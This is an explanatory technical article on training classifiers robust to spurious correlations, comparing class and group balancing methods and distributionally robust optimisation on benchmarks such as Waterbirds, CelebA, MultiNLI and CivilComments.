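# Distributionally robust optimisation and class rebalancing as remedies for spurious correlations

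## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

Distributionally robust optimisation and class rebalancing are two families of methods for training a classifier when some patterns in its training data will not hold in use. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few categories. Ordinary training is designed to make it accurate on average over a set of examples, each labelled with the correct category. If nearly every photograph of a seabird in that set shows the sea, a classifier can do well on average by recognising the sea, but it will then misclassify a gull in a car park. Both families of methods give the few examples that break the pattern more weight than they have in ordinary training.

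Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in all the data the model will meet. A *core feature*, such as the bird itself, is one whose link with the label holds everywhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes the same fault in chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals, and in hate-speech detectors that relied on dialect and so raised a disproportionate number of false alarms.

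*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) makes the distinction precise by splitting each input into a core part and a spurious part, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. The label depends only on the core part, so the background adds no information about the label once the boat is fully known. But boats and blue backgrounds are correlated, so the background still helps a model that has captured the boat imperfectly. Bombari and Mondelli measure a model's reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

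They then prove that, for linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the penalty strength that gives the lowest loss on fresh data of the same kind lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rising. The proof assumes Gaussian data, though their experiments on coloured digits and small photographs agree with it. So a model that relies on the background may be correctly minimising its training objective, and a better average score does not show that the shortcut has gone.

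### Groups and the average loss

To find where a shortcut fails, we sort the examples into *groups*. Each group contains all the examples with a given label and a given value of the spurious feature. The spurious correlation holds in the *majority groups* and fails in the *minority groups*, which are smaller.

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the scenery. The training set has 4,795 images:

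- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 1,057 waterbirds on water
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land

(The table in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, has the same four counts with land and water exchanged in its headings, which would make the 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues give them as waterbirds on land.)

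A classifier that predicts the label from the background alone is right on all 4,555 images in the two majority groups, which make up 95.0% of the training set, and wrong on the other 240. A classifier that uses only the bird and is 90% accurate on any background has a lower average accuracy, so choosing between the two by average accuracy favours the one that relies on the background.

Ordinary training makes its choice in much the same way. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

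$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. If $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $\hat{L}_g$ the mean loss on them, the same average becomes

$$\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{L}_g(\theta).$$

On Waterbirds the coefficients $n_g/n$ are 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. If all four groups start with the same loss, a 1.6% cut in the loss on landbirds on land offsets a doubling of the loss on waterbirds on land.

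Hence the measure that nearly all work on the subject reports. *Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a classifier $f$ and a test set whose examples in group $g$ form the set $D_g$,

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero, and the rule that looks at the bird has 90%. The measure is also a floor. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so if only the proportions of the groups change between training and use, accuracy cannot fall below the worst group's. *Worst-group error*, which some papers prefer, is the same quantity subtracted from 100%.

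Computing worst-group accuracy requires the value of the spurious feature for every test example, although the model is not given it. The worst group is also often small, which makes the figure noisy. The test set of CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces, has 180 blond men, so one misclassified image lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The measure has spread nonetheless, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies the same formula to models that classify images from text descriptions without training on the task.

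### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on rebalancing comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They date from 2021 or earlier, but *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (November 2026) still reports average and worst-group accuracy on all four. The table gives the size of each training group, using counts from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

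| Benchmark | Label | Training examples, by value of the spurious feature | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| CelebA | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
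| MultiNLI | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

Sagawa and colleagues made **Waterbirds** by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another, using ocean or natural lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation set, which is used to choose training settings, and in the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, according to the counts in *SAGE* (2026), and the test set has 642 on each.

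The validation set lacks the skew of the training data, which makes the benchmark easier than most real problems. With that skew, a validation set of the same size would hold about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single changed answer would move the accuracy on them by seven points. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning for the worst group to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. The test set lacks the skew too, so a rule that predicts from the background alone would score 50% on it. For average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's score back to 95%.

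Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some background scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" might also show waterbirds, and that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names. Likely examples appear in a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee among the water birds. None of the three is a water bird, but all their names contain "tern", the name of a bird that is, which looks very much like the result of a careless text search. Most published results still use the uncorrected labels because researchers want to compare their figures with older ones, and Hill and colleagues say explicitly that they use them.

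**CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Gender is a less straightforward shortcut than scenery, because only 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. "Not blond" is therefore the better guess for either sex, and the largest group, women who are not blond, goes against any association of women with blond hair. Gender only shifts the odds, so it matters when the hair colour is unclear, and relying on it harms accuracy on the 1,387 blond men, who make up under 1% of the training set.

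**MultiNLI** tests natural language inference. Given a pair of sentences, the model must predict whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The people paid to write the sentences tended to produce contradictions by adding a negation, so 76.1% of the training pairs with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions. Only about 7% of the 206,175 training pairs have one of these words there, however, and the three labels are equally common, so the shortcut doesn't help on most pairs. The smallest group is entailment with a negation, at 1,521 pairs.

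**CivilComments** contains comments from the comment sections of websites. The version in general use is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes in data between training and use. It has about 450,000 comments, some 269,000 of them for training. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is whether it mentions a demographic identity. Of the training comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, against 7.9% of the rest. The official measure pairs each of eight identities (male, female, White, Black, LGBTQ, Muslim, Christian and other religion) with the two labels, giving 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice*. Many training methods need groups that do not overlap, so researchers often merge the eight identities into a single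 yes-or-no feature, as in the table, to give four groups. Some papers report worst-group accuracy over the four groups and others over the 16, which are different quantities.

The four benchmarks differ in how much of their difficulty comes from the shortcut, which Bell and colleagues tried to measure. They trained the same network twice, once by ERM and once with every example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Then they compared the probabilities that the two networks gave to the correct labels in the worst test group, and took the logarithm of the ratio. A high value means that weighting against the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32, CivilComments 1.00 and MultiNLI −0.15. Since the weighting did not help the worst group on MultiNLI, a method that does well there may succeed for another reason. They also found that a method's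 ranking can change sharply between benchmarks. In one set of published results, the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

### How ordinary training fares

The remedies first became known through comparison with baselines from 2019. Sagawa and colleagues took two networks pretrained on large datasets, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and fine-tuned them by ERM with standard settings until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly.

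| Benchmark | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy barely reflects errors on small groups. On Waterbirds, a network that misclassifies four in ten waterbirds on land loses less than half a point of average accuracy as a result, because those birds make up 1.2% of the total. On CelebA, the network labels most blond men as not blond. The Waterbirds network's 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land is still far above the zero it would get by classifying by background alone, so it has learned something about the birds and combines that with the background.

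A year later, *WILDS* reported an ERM baseline for CivilComments of 92.2% average and 56.0% worst-group accuracy. The average overstates how well the model detects toxicity, because 88.7% of the training comments are non-toxic and a program that always answered "non-toxic" would come within a few points of it.

The networks in the middle column of the table answer correctly on practically every training example, including those from minority groups, and fail only on new ones. A model with enough capacity to fit every training example is *overparameterised*. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that such a model can use the shortcut for the majority groups and memorise the minority examples one by one, which also makes many attempts at reweighting less effective.

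Idrissi and colleagues later tuned ERM to 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, well above the 2019 baselines, so beating only the 2019 figures is weak evidence for a remedy. The same caution applies to the effect of correcting wrong labels. *MaskTune* reports 80.8% for ERM on its corrected version of Waterbirds and compares this with the 60% from 2019, as if cleaning the data had made the difference. Tuning alone took ERM past 80% on the uncorrected images, so the cleaning may explain little of the gain.

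### Changing what the average rewards

All the remedies start from the weights that the average loss gives to each group. By default, each weight is the group's share of the training set, but a training procedure can use other weights. If the four Waterbirds groups are weighted equally, the accuracy of the background rule drops from 95% to 50%, while the rule that looks at the bird stays at 90%, so the average loss no longer favours the background rule. Individual pictures are then weighted very unevenly, with one waterbird on land counting as much as 62 landbirds on land.

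Balancing sets the new proportions in advance, by discarding examples, drawing some of them more often or multiplying their loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation adjusts the weights during training, increasing the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Last-layer retraining starts with ordinary ERM, then freezes all but the final layer, which maps features to a label, and refits that layer on balanced data. In their basic form, the methods that balance groups all require someone to have suspected that the background was a problem and recorded it for each bird.

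## Balancing classes and groups by subsampling, upsampling and upweighting

The three ways of balancing are *subsampling* (discarding examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest), *upsampling* (drawing examples of small classes or groups more often) and *upweighting* (giving those examples more weight in the loss). Each can balance classes instead of groups, which requires only class labels. Some papers use other names. Idrissi and colleagues call upsampling "reweighting", and Hill and colleagues call subsampling "subsetting".

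### How the three procedures work

Suppose a training set has $n$ examples in $G$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$. The formulas below also apply to class balancing if $g$ is a class and $G$ is the number of classes.

Subsampling picks $\min_g n_g$ examples at random from each group, once, and trains only on those. This can discard most of the data. Balancing Waterbirds by class leaves 2,226 of its 4,795 images, and balancing it by group leaves 224, because the smallest group has 56. On CelebA, group subsampling keeps 5,548 of 162,770 images.

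Upsampling changes how the training program fills each mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one update of the network. The program picks one of the $G$ groups uniformly at random, then one of that group's $n_g$ examples uniformly, so each draw selects a given example in group $g$ with probability $1/(G n_g)$. In an epoch (as many draws as there are training examples), the program draws each waterbird on land about 21 times. It draws each landbird on land about once every three epochs.

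Upweighting leaves the draws alone and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),\qquad w_g=\frac{n}{G\,n_g},$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. On Waterbirds the four weights are 21.4 for waterbirds on land, 6.5 for landbirds on water, 1.1 for waterbirds on water and 0.34 for landbirds on land. To balance two classes, Hill and colleagues instead give the larger class a weight of 1 and the smaller class a weight equal to the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.3 on Waterbirds, 5.7 on CelebA and 7.8 on CivilComments. The two conventions differ only by a constant factor.

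These weights follow from importance sampling, which Shen and Zhao (2025) apply to this problem in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*. The expected loss on a test distribution equals the expected loss on the training distribution with each example weighted by $p_{\text{test}}(x,y)/p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$. When the two distributions differ only in their group proportions, and the test proportions are equal, this ratio reduces to $(1/G)/(n_g/n)$, which is $w_g$. The training data must contain examples from every group in the test data, so reweighting could not compensate for a training set with no waterbirds on land.

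Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective. The expected loss of an upsampled draw is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \hat{L}_g$, the unweighted mean of the group losses. In the upweighted average, $w_g$ cancels the group-size factor $n_g/n$, which leaves the same expression.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove that subsampling has the same objective as upsampling and upweighting when data is unlimited. The objectives differ with a finite dataset because a subsampled network trains on only one fixed subset of the images. Upsampling and upweighting use all the images but give a few of them much more influence.

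Even with the same objective, upsampling and upweighting can train differently. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction of each update from one mini-batch, and the two procedures differ in how noisy that estimate is. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compute the variance. Let $f_g$ be a group's share of the data, $a_g$ the share it should have, and $\nabla L_g$ its gradient, which they take to be the same for every member of the group. With $m$ for the expected gradient, the covariance of a single-example estimate is

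$$\sum_g a_g\nabla L_g\nabla L_g^{\top}-mm^{\top}\ \text{(upsampling)},\qquad \sum_g \frac{a_g^2}{f_g}\nabla L_g\nabla L_g^{\top}-mm^{\top}\ \text{(upweighting)}.$$

Upweighting multiplies each group's term in the loss by $a_g/f_g$, which is 21 for waterbirds on land. About two in three mini-batches of 32 contain no waterbird on land, and in the rest each such image has a weight of 21. Upsampling puts about eight such images in every batch.

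An and colleagues demonstrate the effect of this noise in a problem with one parameter and two minima. The better minimum belongs to a group that should count for 60% but makes up 10% of the data. At a learning rate of 0.5, an upweighted run that started near the better minimum jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while a resampled run stayed. They also show that if the two groups should count almost equally, upweighting is stable at the better minimum only when the learning rate is below about four times the small group's share of the data, or 0.4 for a share of 10%. Resampling is stable up to a learning rate of about 2, whatever the share. A smaller learning rate or a larger batch reduces the noise, so the result matters mainly when practitioners reuse settings from ordinary training.

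### What balancing does to the correlation

Balancing classes removes the imbalance between labels, but not the link between label and background. It multiplies every example of a class by the same factor, so the mix of backgrounds within each class stays as it was. If $s$ is the value of the spurious feature, the balanced data have

$$P(y\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}P(s\mid y')}.$$

In Waterbirds, 95.0% of landbirds appear on land and 95.0% of waterbirds appear on water, and balancing the classes does not change these proportions. Balancing raises the share of waterbirds among images with a water background from 85.2% to 95.0%, and lowers the share of landbirds among images with a land background from 98.4% to 95.0%. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore equally accurate on both backgrounds after balancing, and its overall accuracy remains 95.0%.

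The table shows how class balancing affects each group, calculated from the training counts. The last column gives the number of examples that class subsampling keeps, or the expected number where the draw is random.

| Benchmark | Group | Original share | Share after class balancing | Left after class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 73.0% | 47.5% | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | landbird, water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 56 |
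| Waterbirds | waterbird, land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird, water | 22.0% | 47.5% | 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 44.0% | 25.9% | 12,550 |
| CelebA | not blond, male | 41.1% | 24.1% | 11,717 |
| CelebA | blond, female | 14.1% | 47.1% | 22,880 |
| CelebA | blond, male | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 55.1% | 31.1% | 18,958 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, identity | 33.6% | 18.9% | 11,557 |
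| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 20.9% | 12,731 |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 6.6% | 29.1% | 17,784 |

On CelebA, class balancing raises the weight of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. The correlation between gender and hair colour again remains, and gender alone becomes more predictive of the label. Before balancing, "not blond" is the best guess for both men and women. After balancing, blond people account for 64.6% of the weight among women and 10.6% among men, so a rule that labels every woman blond and every man not blond has a weighted accuracy of 71%.

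Balancing the classes still improves accuracy on blond men, because it multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7 for both sexes. With ordinary training, a network learns to answer "not blond" when a man's hair is hard to judge, and balancing weakens this tendency.

Group balancing removes the correlation between background and label. On Waterbirds, each of the four groups gets a quarter of the weight, so waterbirds make up half the weight on each background. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that keeps the original proportions of classes and backgrounds and removes only their dependence, by giving each example the weight $P(y)P(s)/P(y,s)$. On Waterbirds, this would give waterbirds 23% of the weight on each background. It would also shrink waterbirds on water from 22% of the total weight to 6%, making them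 the smallest group, which matters if the aim is worst-group accuracy.

They compared the two kinds of balancing directly. In one experiment, they trained a language model to predict whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful, after adding a shortcut by altering common words such as "the" in two different ways. The model scored 9.2% on its worst group with class balancing and 39.9% when class and shortcut were balanced jointly. Both scores are low, but the gap is what one would expect if class balancing leaves a shortcut in place. In another experiment, on handwritten digits with coloured noise at the top of the image, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%, and they could not recover the colour from the resulting network's internal features.

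Group balancing can only remove a correlation with a recorded feature, which may not be the one in the network's input. Schrouff and colleagues built a digit task in which the noise is one colour if the label and the recorded feature are both 0, and a second colour otherwise. After balancing, the label and the feature are independent, but the colour still predicts the label. The first colour occurs only with label 0, and two thirds of the images with the second colour have label 1. The balanced model had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A model that uses only the colour would also score zero, because it would be wrong on every image with label 0 and feature 1.

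Errors in the group labels do similar damage. Suppose the classes are balanced, the background matches the bird in 95% of images, and 5% of the background labels are wrong. Majority images mislabelled as minority are then as numerous as correctly labelled minority images, so half of the images labelled as minority actually belong to the majority. By the formula in Stromberg and colleagues, the background still matches the bird in about 75% of the group-balanced data, instead of the intended 50%. They prove, for a linear classifier and an idealised distribution of features, that subsampling and upweighting lose worst-group accuracy at the same rate as label errors increase, and that both fall to the level of ordinary training when the labels are random.

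A network may also fail to learn the core feature when the shortcut is uninformative. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even, with the parity of the largest number as a shortcut. None of the runs learned to use the sum when the shortcut was right half the time, but 77% did when it was right 90% of the time. This effect appeared only in two-layer networks; one-layer networks trained on imbalanced data got stuck on the shortcut. The task is artificial and very different from classifying photographs of birds, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that balanced data are always best.

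### Results with careful tuning

Idrissi and colleagues tested upsampling and subsampling, by class and by group, on all four benchmarks. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives each method's mean worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

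| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Upsampling by class | 86.1% | 82.9% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Subsampling by class | 82.4% | 79.9% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Upsampling by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |

The gains from class upsampling fit the calculation above. They are largest on CivilComments, where class balancing brings the four groups fairly close to equal weight, and negligible on Waterbirds, where it leaves the shortcut as accurate as before, and on MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size. The 3.2-point gain on CelebA is within the spread between runs.

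Group balancing does better than class balancing throughout, and group subsampling comes within two points of group DRO's average over the four benchmarks. Group subsampling also trains faster than ERM, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39.

On Waterbirds, class subsampling and group subsampling both leave about 56 landbirds on water and exactly 56 waterbirds on land. Class subsampling also keeps about 1,057 images in each majority group, while group subsampling cuts these groups to 56 as well. Yet the network trained on the 224 group-subsampled images beat the one trained on the 2,226 class-subsampled images by almost seven points. The extra 2,000 images all show a bird on its usual background, and they appear to have done harm by making the background useful for predicting the class.

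### What happens when training runs long

Idrissi and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, so their results don't show what happens with further training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained to convergence instead, using standard settings and three random seeds. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, an image network pretrained on a large photo collection, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. On CelebA they ran about three times as many updates as usual. They left MultiNLI out of the comparison because its classes are already balanced.

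On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class upsampling and class upweighting fell sharply during training, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. The two methods followed similar curves, as their shared objective would suggest, while class subsampling did not collapse. Upsampling and upweighting did not collapse on Waterbirds, which has the mildest class imbalance of the three datasets. LaBonte and colleagues found the same pattern on the image benchmarks with two other families of networks.

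LaBonte and colleagues believe the collapse comes from overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class, such as the 1,387 blond men, though they do not test this directly. Over 20 epochs, class upsampling draws each blond face about 67 times and each non-blond face about 12 times. A large network can memorise a face that appears that often, and memorising some blond men does not help it classify others. The explanation fits their observations that the collapse occurred on the benchmarks with the largest class imbalance and that well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent it. It also fits an earlier result of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that subsampling the majority helps minority groups in overparameterised models where upweighting the minority fails.

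Hill and colleagues later found that group upsampling and group upweighting also collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and that only upweighting collapsed on MultiNLI. They attribute the MultiNLI result to excess weight on noisy minority examples, but upsampling gives those examples the same total weight. The greater gradient noise of upweighting, which An and colleagues describe, would explain the difference better, although nobody has tested this on MultiNLI.

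In the tuned experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group upsampling and by 1.5 for group subsampling when they considered only runs with weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and no early stopping. They suggest that early stopping works by making upsampling resemble subsampling, because a model trained on examples drawn with replacement has used only some of the majority examples when training stops. They estimate that their best CelebA run, which they say stopped after three epochs, had used 44% of the majority examples. But their formula, $1-(1-1/N)^k$ for $k$ draws from $N$ examples, gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. Early stopping probably helps simply because the network has less time to memorise the rare examples.

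### Mixing subsampling with upsampling

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that they call mixture balancing. It has two steps:

1. Discard examples from the larger class at random until the ratio between the classes reaches a chosen value, such as 2:1.
2. Train on what remains, with upsampling to make each mini-batch class-balanced in expectation.

At a ratio of 1:1, the method is the same as plain subsampling, and at the dataset's original ratio it is the same as plain upsampling. On Waterbirds at 2:1, it keeps 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds, including about 111 of the 184 on water, and draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under plain upsampling. On CivilComments at 3:1, it keeps 91,545 of the 238,523 non-toxic comments and draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one, compared with 7.8 times under plain upsampling.

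The 2:1 mixture reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the 3:1 mixture reached 77.6% on CivilComments, both higher than all three plain methods. The margin on Waterbirds is small, since plain upsampling scored 79.9% and each figure is a mean of three runs. On CelebA, plain subsampling remained best at 74.1%, though mixing made the collapse much milder. LaBonte and colleagues also tried skipping the first step and sampling the whole dataset at the chosen class ratio, but this did worse because the mini-batches remained unbalanced.

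The ratio is another setting to choose, and LaBonte and colleagues first chose it using a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the choice using worst-class accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any class, which needs no group labels. Both criteria led to the same method and ratio on all three benchmarks, which is encouraging, although three is a small number.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the scores from LaBonte and colleagues are lower than the tuned ERM scores in the table above, which came from an older network. They are better evidence of how the methods rank without early stopping than of how well balancing can perform.

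### When balancing classes is enough

Whether class balancing helps depends on which class contains the small groups. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, and the larger class is split almost evenly between women and men. Any method of class balancing therefore raises the weight of blond men, and class subsampling does so without discarding any of them.

Waterbirds has a small group in each class. Class balancing raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% and lowers that of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. Subsampling also discards about 128 of the 184 landbirds on water, which LaBonte and colleagues blame for the poor result. Losing distinct images probably matters more than losing weight, since class upsampling reduces the group's weight by the same amount but keeps all 184 images, and it did better in both sets of experiments.

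On CivilComments, neither class contains a very small group, so class subsampling should be safe, but Idrissi and colleagues measured 51.2% for it, ten points below ERM. They suggest that random subsampling may leave out the rare examples. However, by the counts in the first table above, about 11,557 comments would remain in the smallest of the four groups. The loss of data can't be the reason either, because group subsampling keeps fewer comments (50,924 against 61,030) in similar proportions and scored 71.8%. The cause is unclear, and the low figure may be due more to the particular runs than to the method.

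Class counts alone are not enough to predict whether class subsampling will help or hurt. In both Waterbirds and CelebA, one class is several times larger than the other, yet in long training class subsampling hurts on Waterbirds and works best on CelebA. On this evidence, class upsampling with early stopping is the safer choice without group labels, since it matched or beat ERM on all four benchmarks in the tuned experiments. But choosing when to stop requires some measure of performance on the rare groups, and Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in their validation set for this.

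## Group distributionally robust optimisation

Balancing sets each group's weight before training, based only on the group's size. But groups also differ in how hard they are to learn, so a model trained with equal weights can still perform much worse on one group than on the others. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) sets the weights based on the losses instead. The developer specifies a set of distributions that the model might be used on, and training minimises the model's expected loss on the worst of them.

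### The general objective

The set of possible test distributions is the *uncertainty set*, written $\mathcal{Q}$. DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ L_Q(\theta),$$

where $L_Q(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from $Q$. The inner part finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which the current model has the highest expected loss, and the outer part changes the model to lower that loss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as that of ERM.

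A common choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is a *divergence ball*, which contains every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution $P$. The distance is usually an $f$-divergence, $D_f[Q\|P]=\mathbb{E}_P[f(Q/P)]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. The ratio $Q/P$ acts as a weight on each example, so training against a ball is a form of reweighting that gives the highest weights to the examples with the highest losses. The radius of the ball limits how uneven the weights can become.

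*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is simpler. It is the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution that gives no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its training weight. Suppose that eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1.0 and one has a loss of 3.0. The average loss is 0.48, and the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 2.0, the mean of the two highest. An equivalent formula avoids sorting the examples:

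$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\beta}\left\{\beta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell-\beta)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\beta$ is a threshold that a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses exceed, and only the examples above it affect the gradient.

Neither kind of set requires group labels. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups make up 5.0% of the training images, so for a network that relies on the background, the CVaR at 5% is close to the mean loss on the minority groups. However, the same set contains distributions in which mislabelled birds count 20 times as much as they do in training. A network that has learned to recognise birds will have some of its highest losses on those images, so training will push it to fit the wrong labels. Sagawa and colleagues avoid large divergence balls because of this kind of pessimism, which optimises the model for implausible distributions.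 Very small balls, with a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, avoid the problem but do little more than regularise the model.

CVaR has performed poorly in tests. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, and its main results use no group labels. CVaR training averaged 57.8% worst-group accuracy, against 59.9% for ERM. It beat ERM by six points on Waterbirds but trailed it by 18 on MultiNLI.

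### Why a divergence ball can favour the shortcut

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a deeper problem with divergence balls in classification. For a Pearson ball with a small radius $\delta$, the worst-case expected loss has a closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\delta\,\text{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a classifier with error rate $e$ has a loss variance of $e(1-e)$. With $\delta=0.5$, a rule that classifies Waterbirds images by background has an error rate of 5.0% and a worst-case error of 20.4%. A rule that uses only the bird and is 90% accurate in every group has a worst-case error of 31.2%. Minimising the worst-case error therefore selects the background rule over the bird rule, as ERM does.

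Hu and colleagues prove that, for any $f$-divergence ball, the worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. The worst-case distribution can only move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the amount it can move depends on how many examples are misclassified, not which ones.

In practice, networks train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, for which Hu and colleagues give two further results. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with a ball yields a classifier that is also optimal for the training distribution. For a finite dataset and a model with a single output, any point where DRO training converges is also a point where ordinary training with a steeper loss could converge. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive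 to outliers without making it more robust to a shift.

Their experiments with linear classifiers on eight datasets fit the theory. They trained with a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5 and measured the worst-case error over changes in class proportions. This training reduced the worst-case error relative to ERM on only two of the datasets, and it raised the ordinary error on all eight, though sometimes only slightly.

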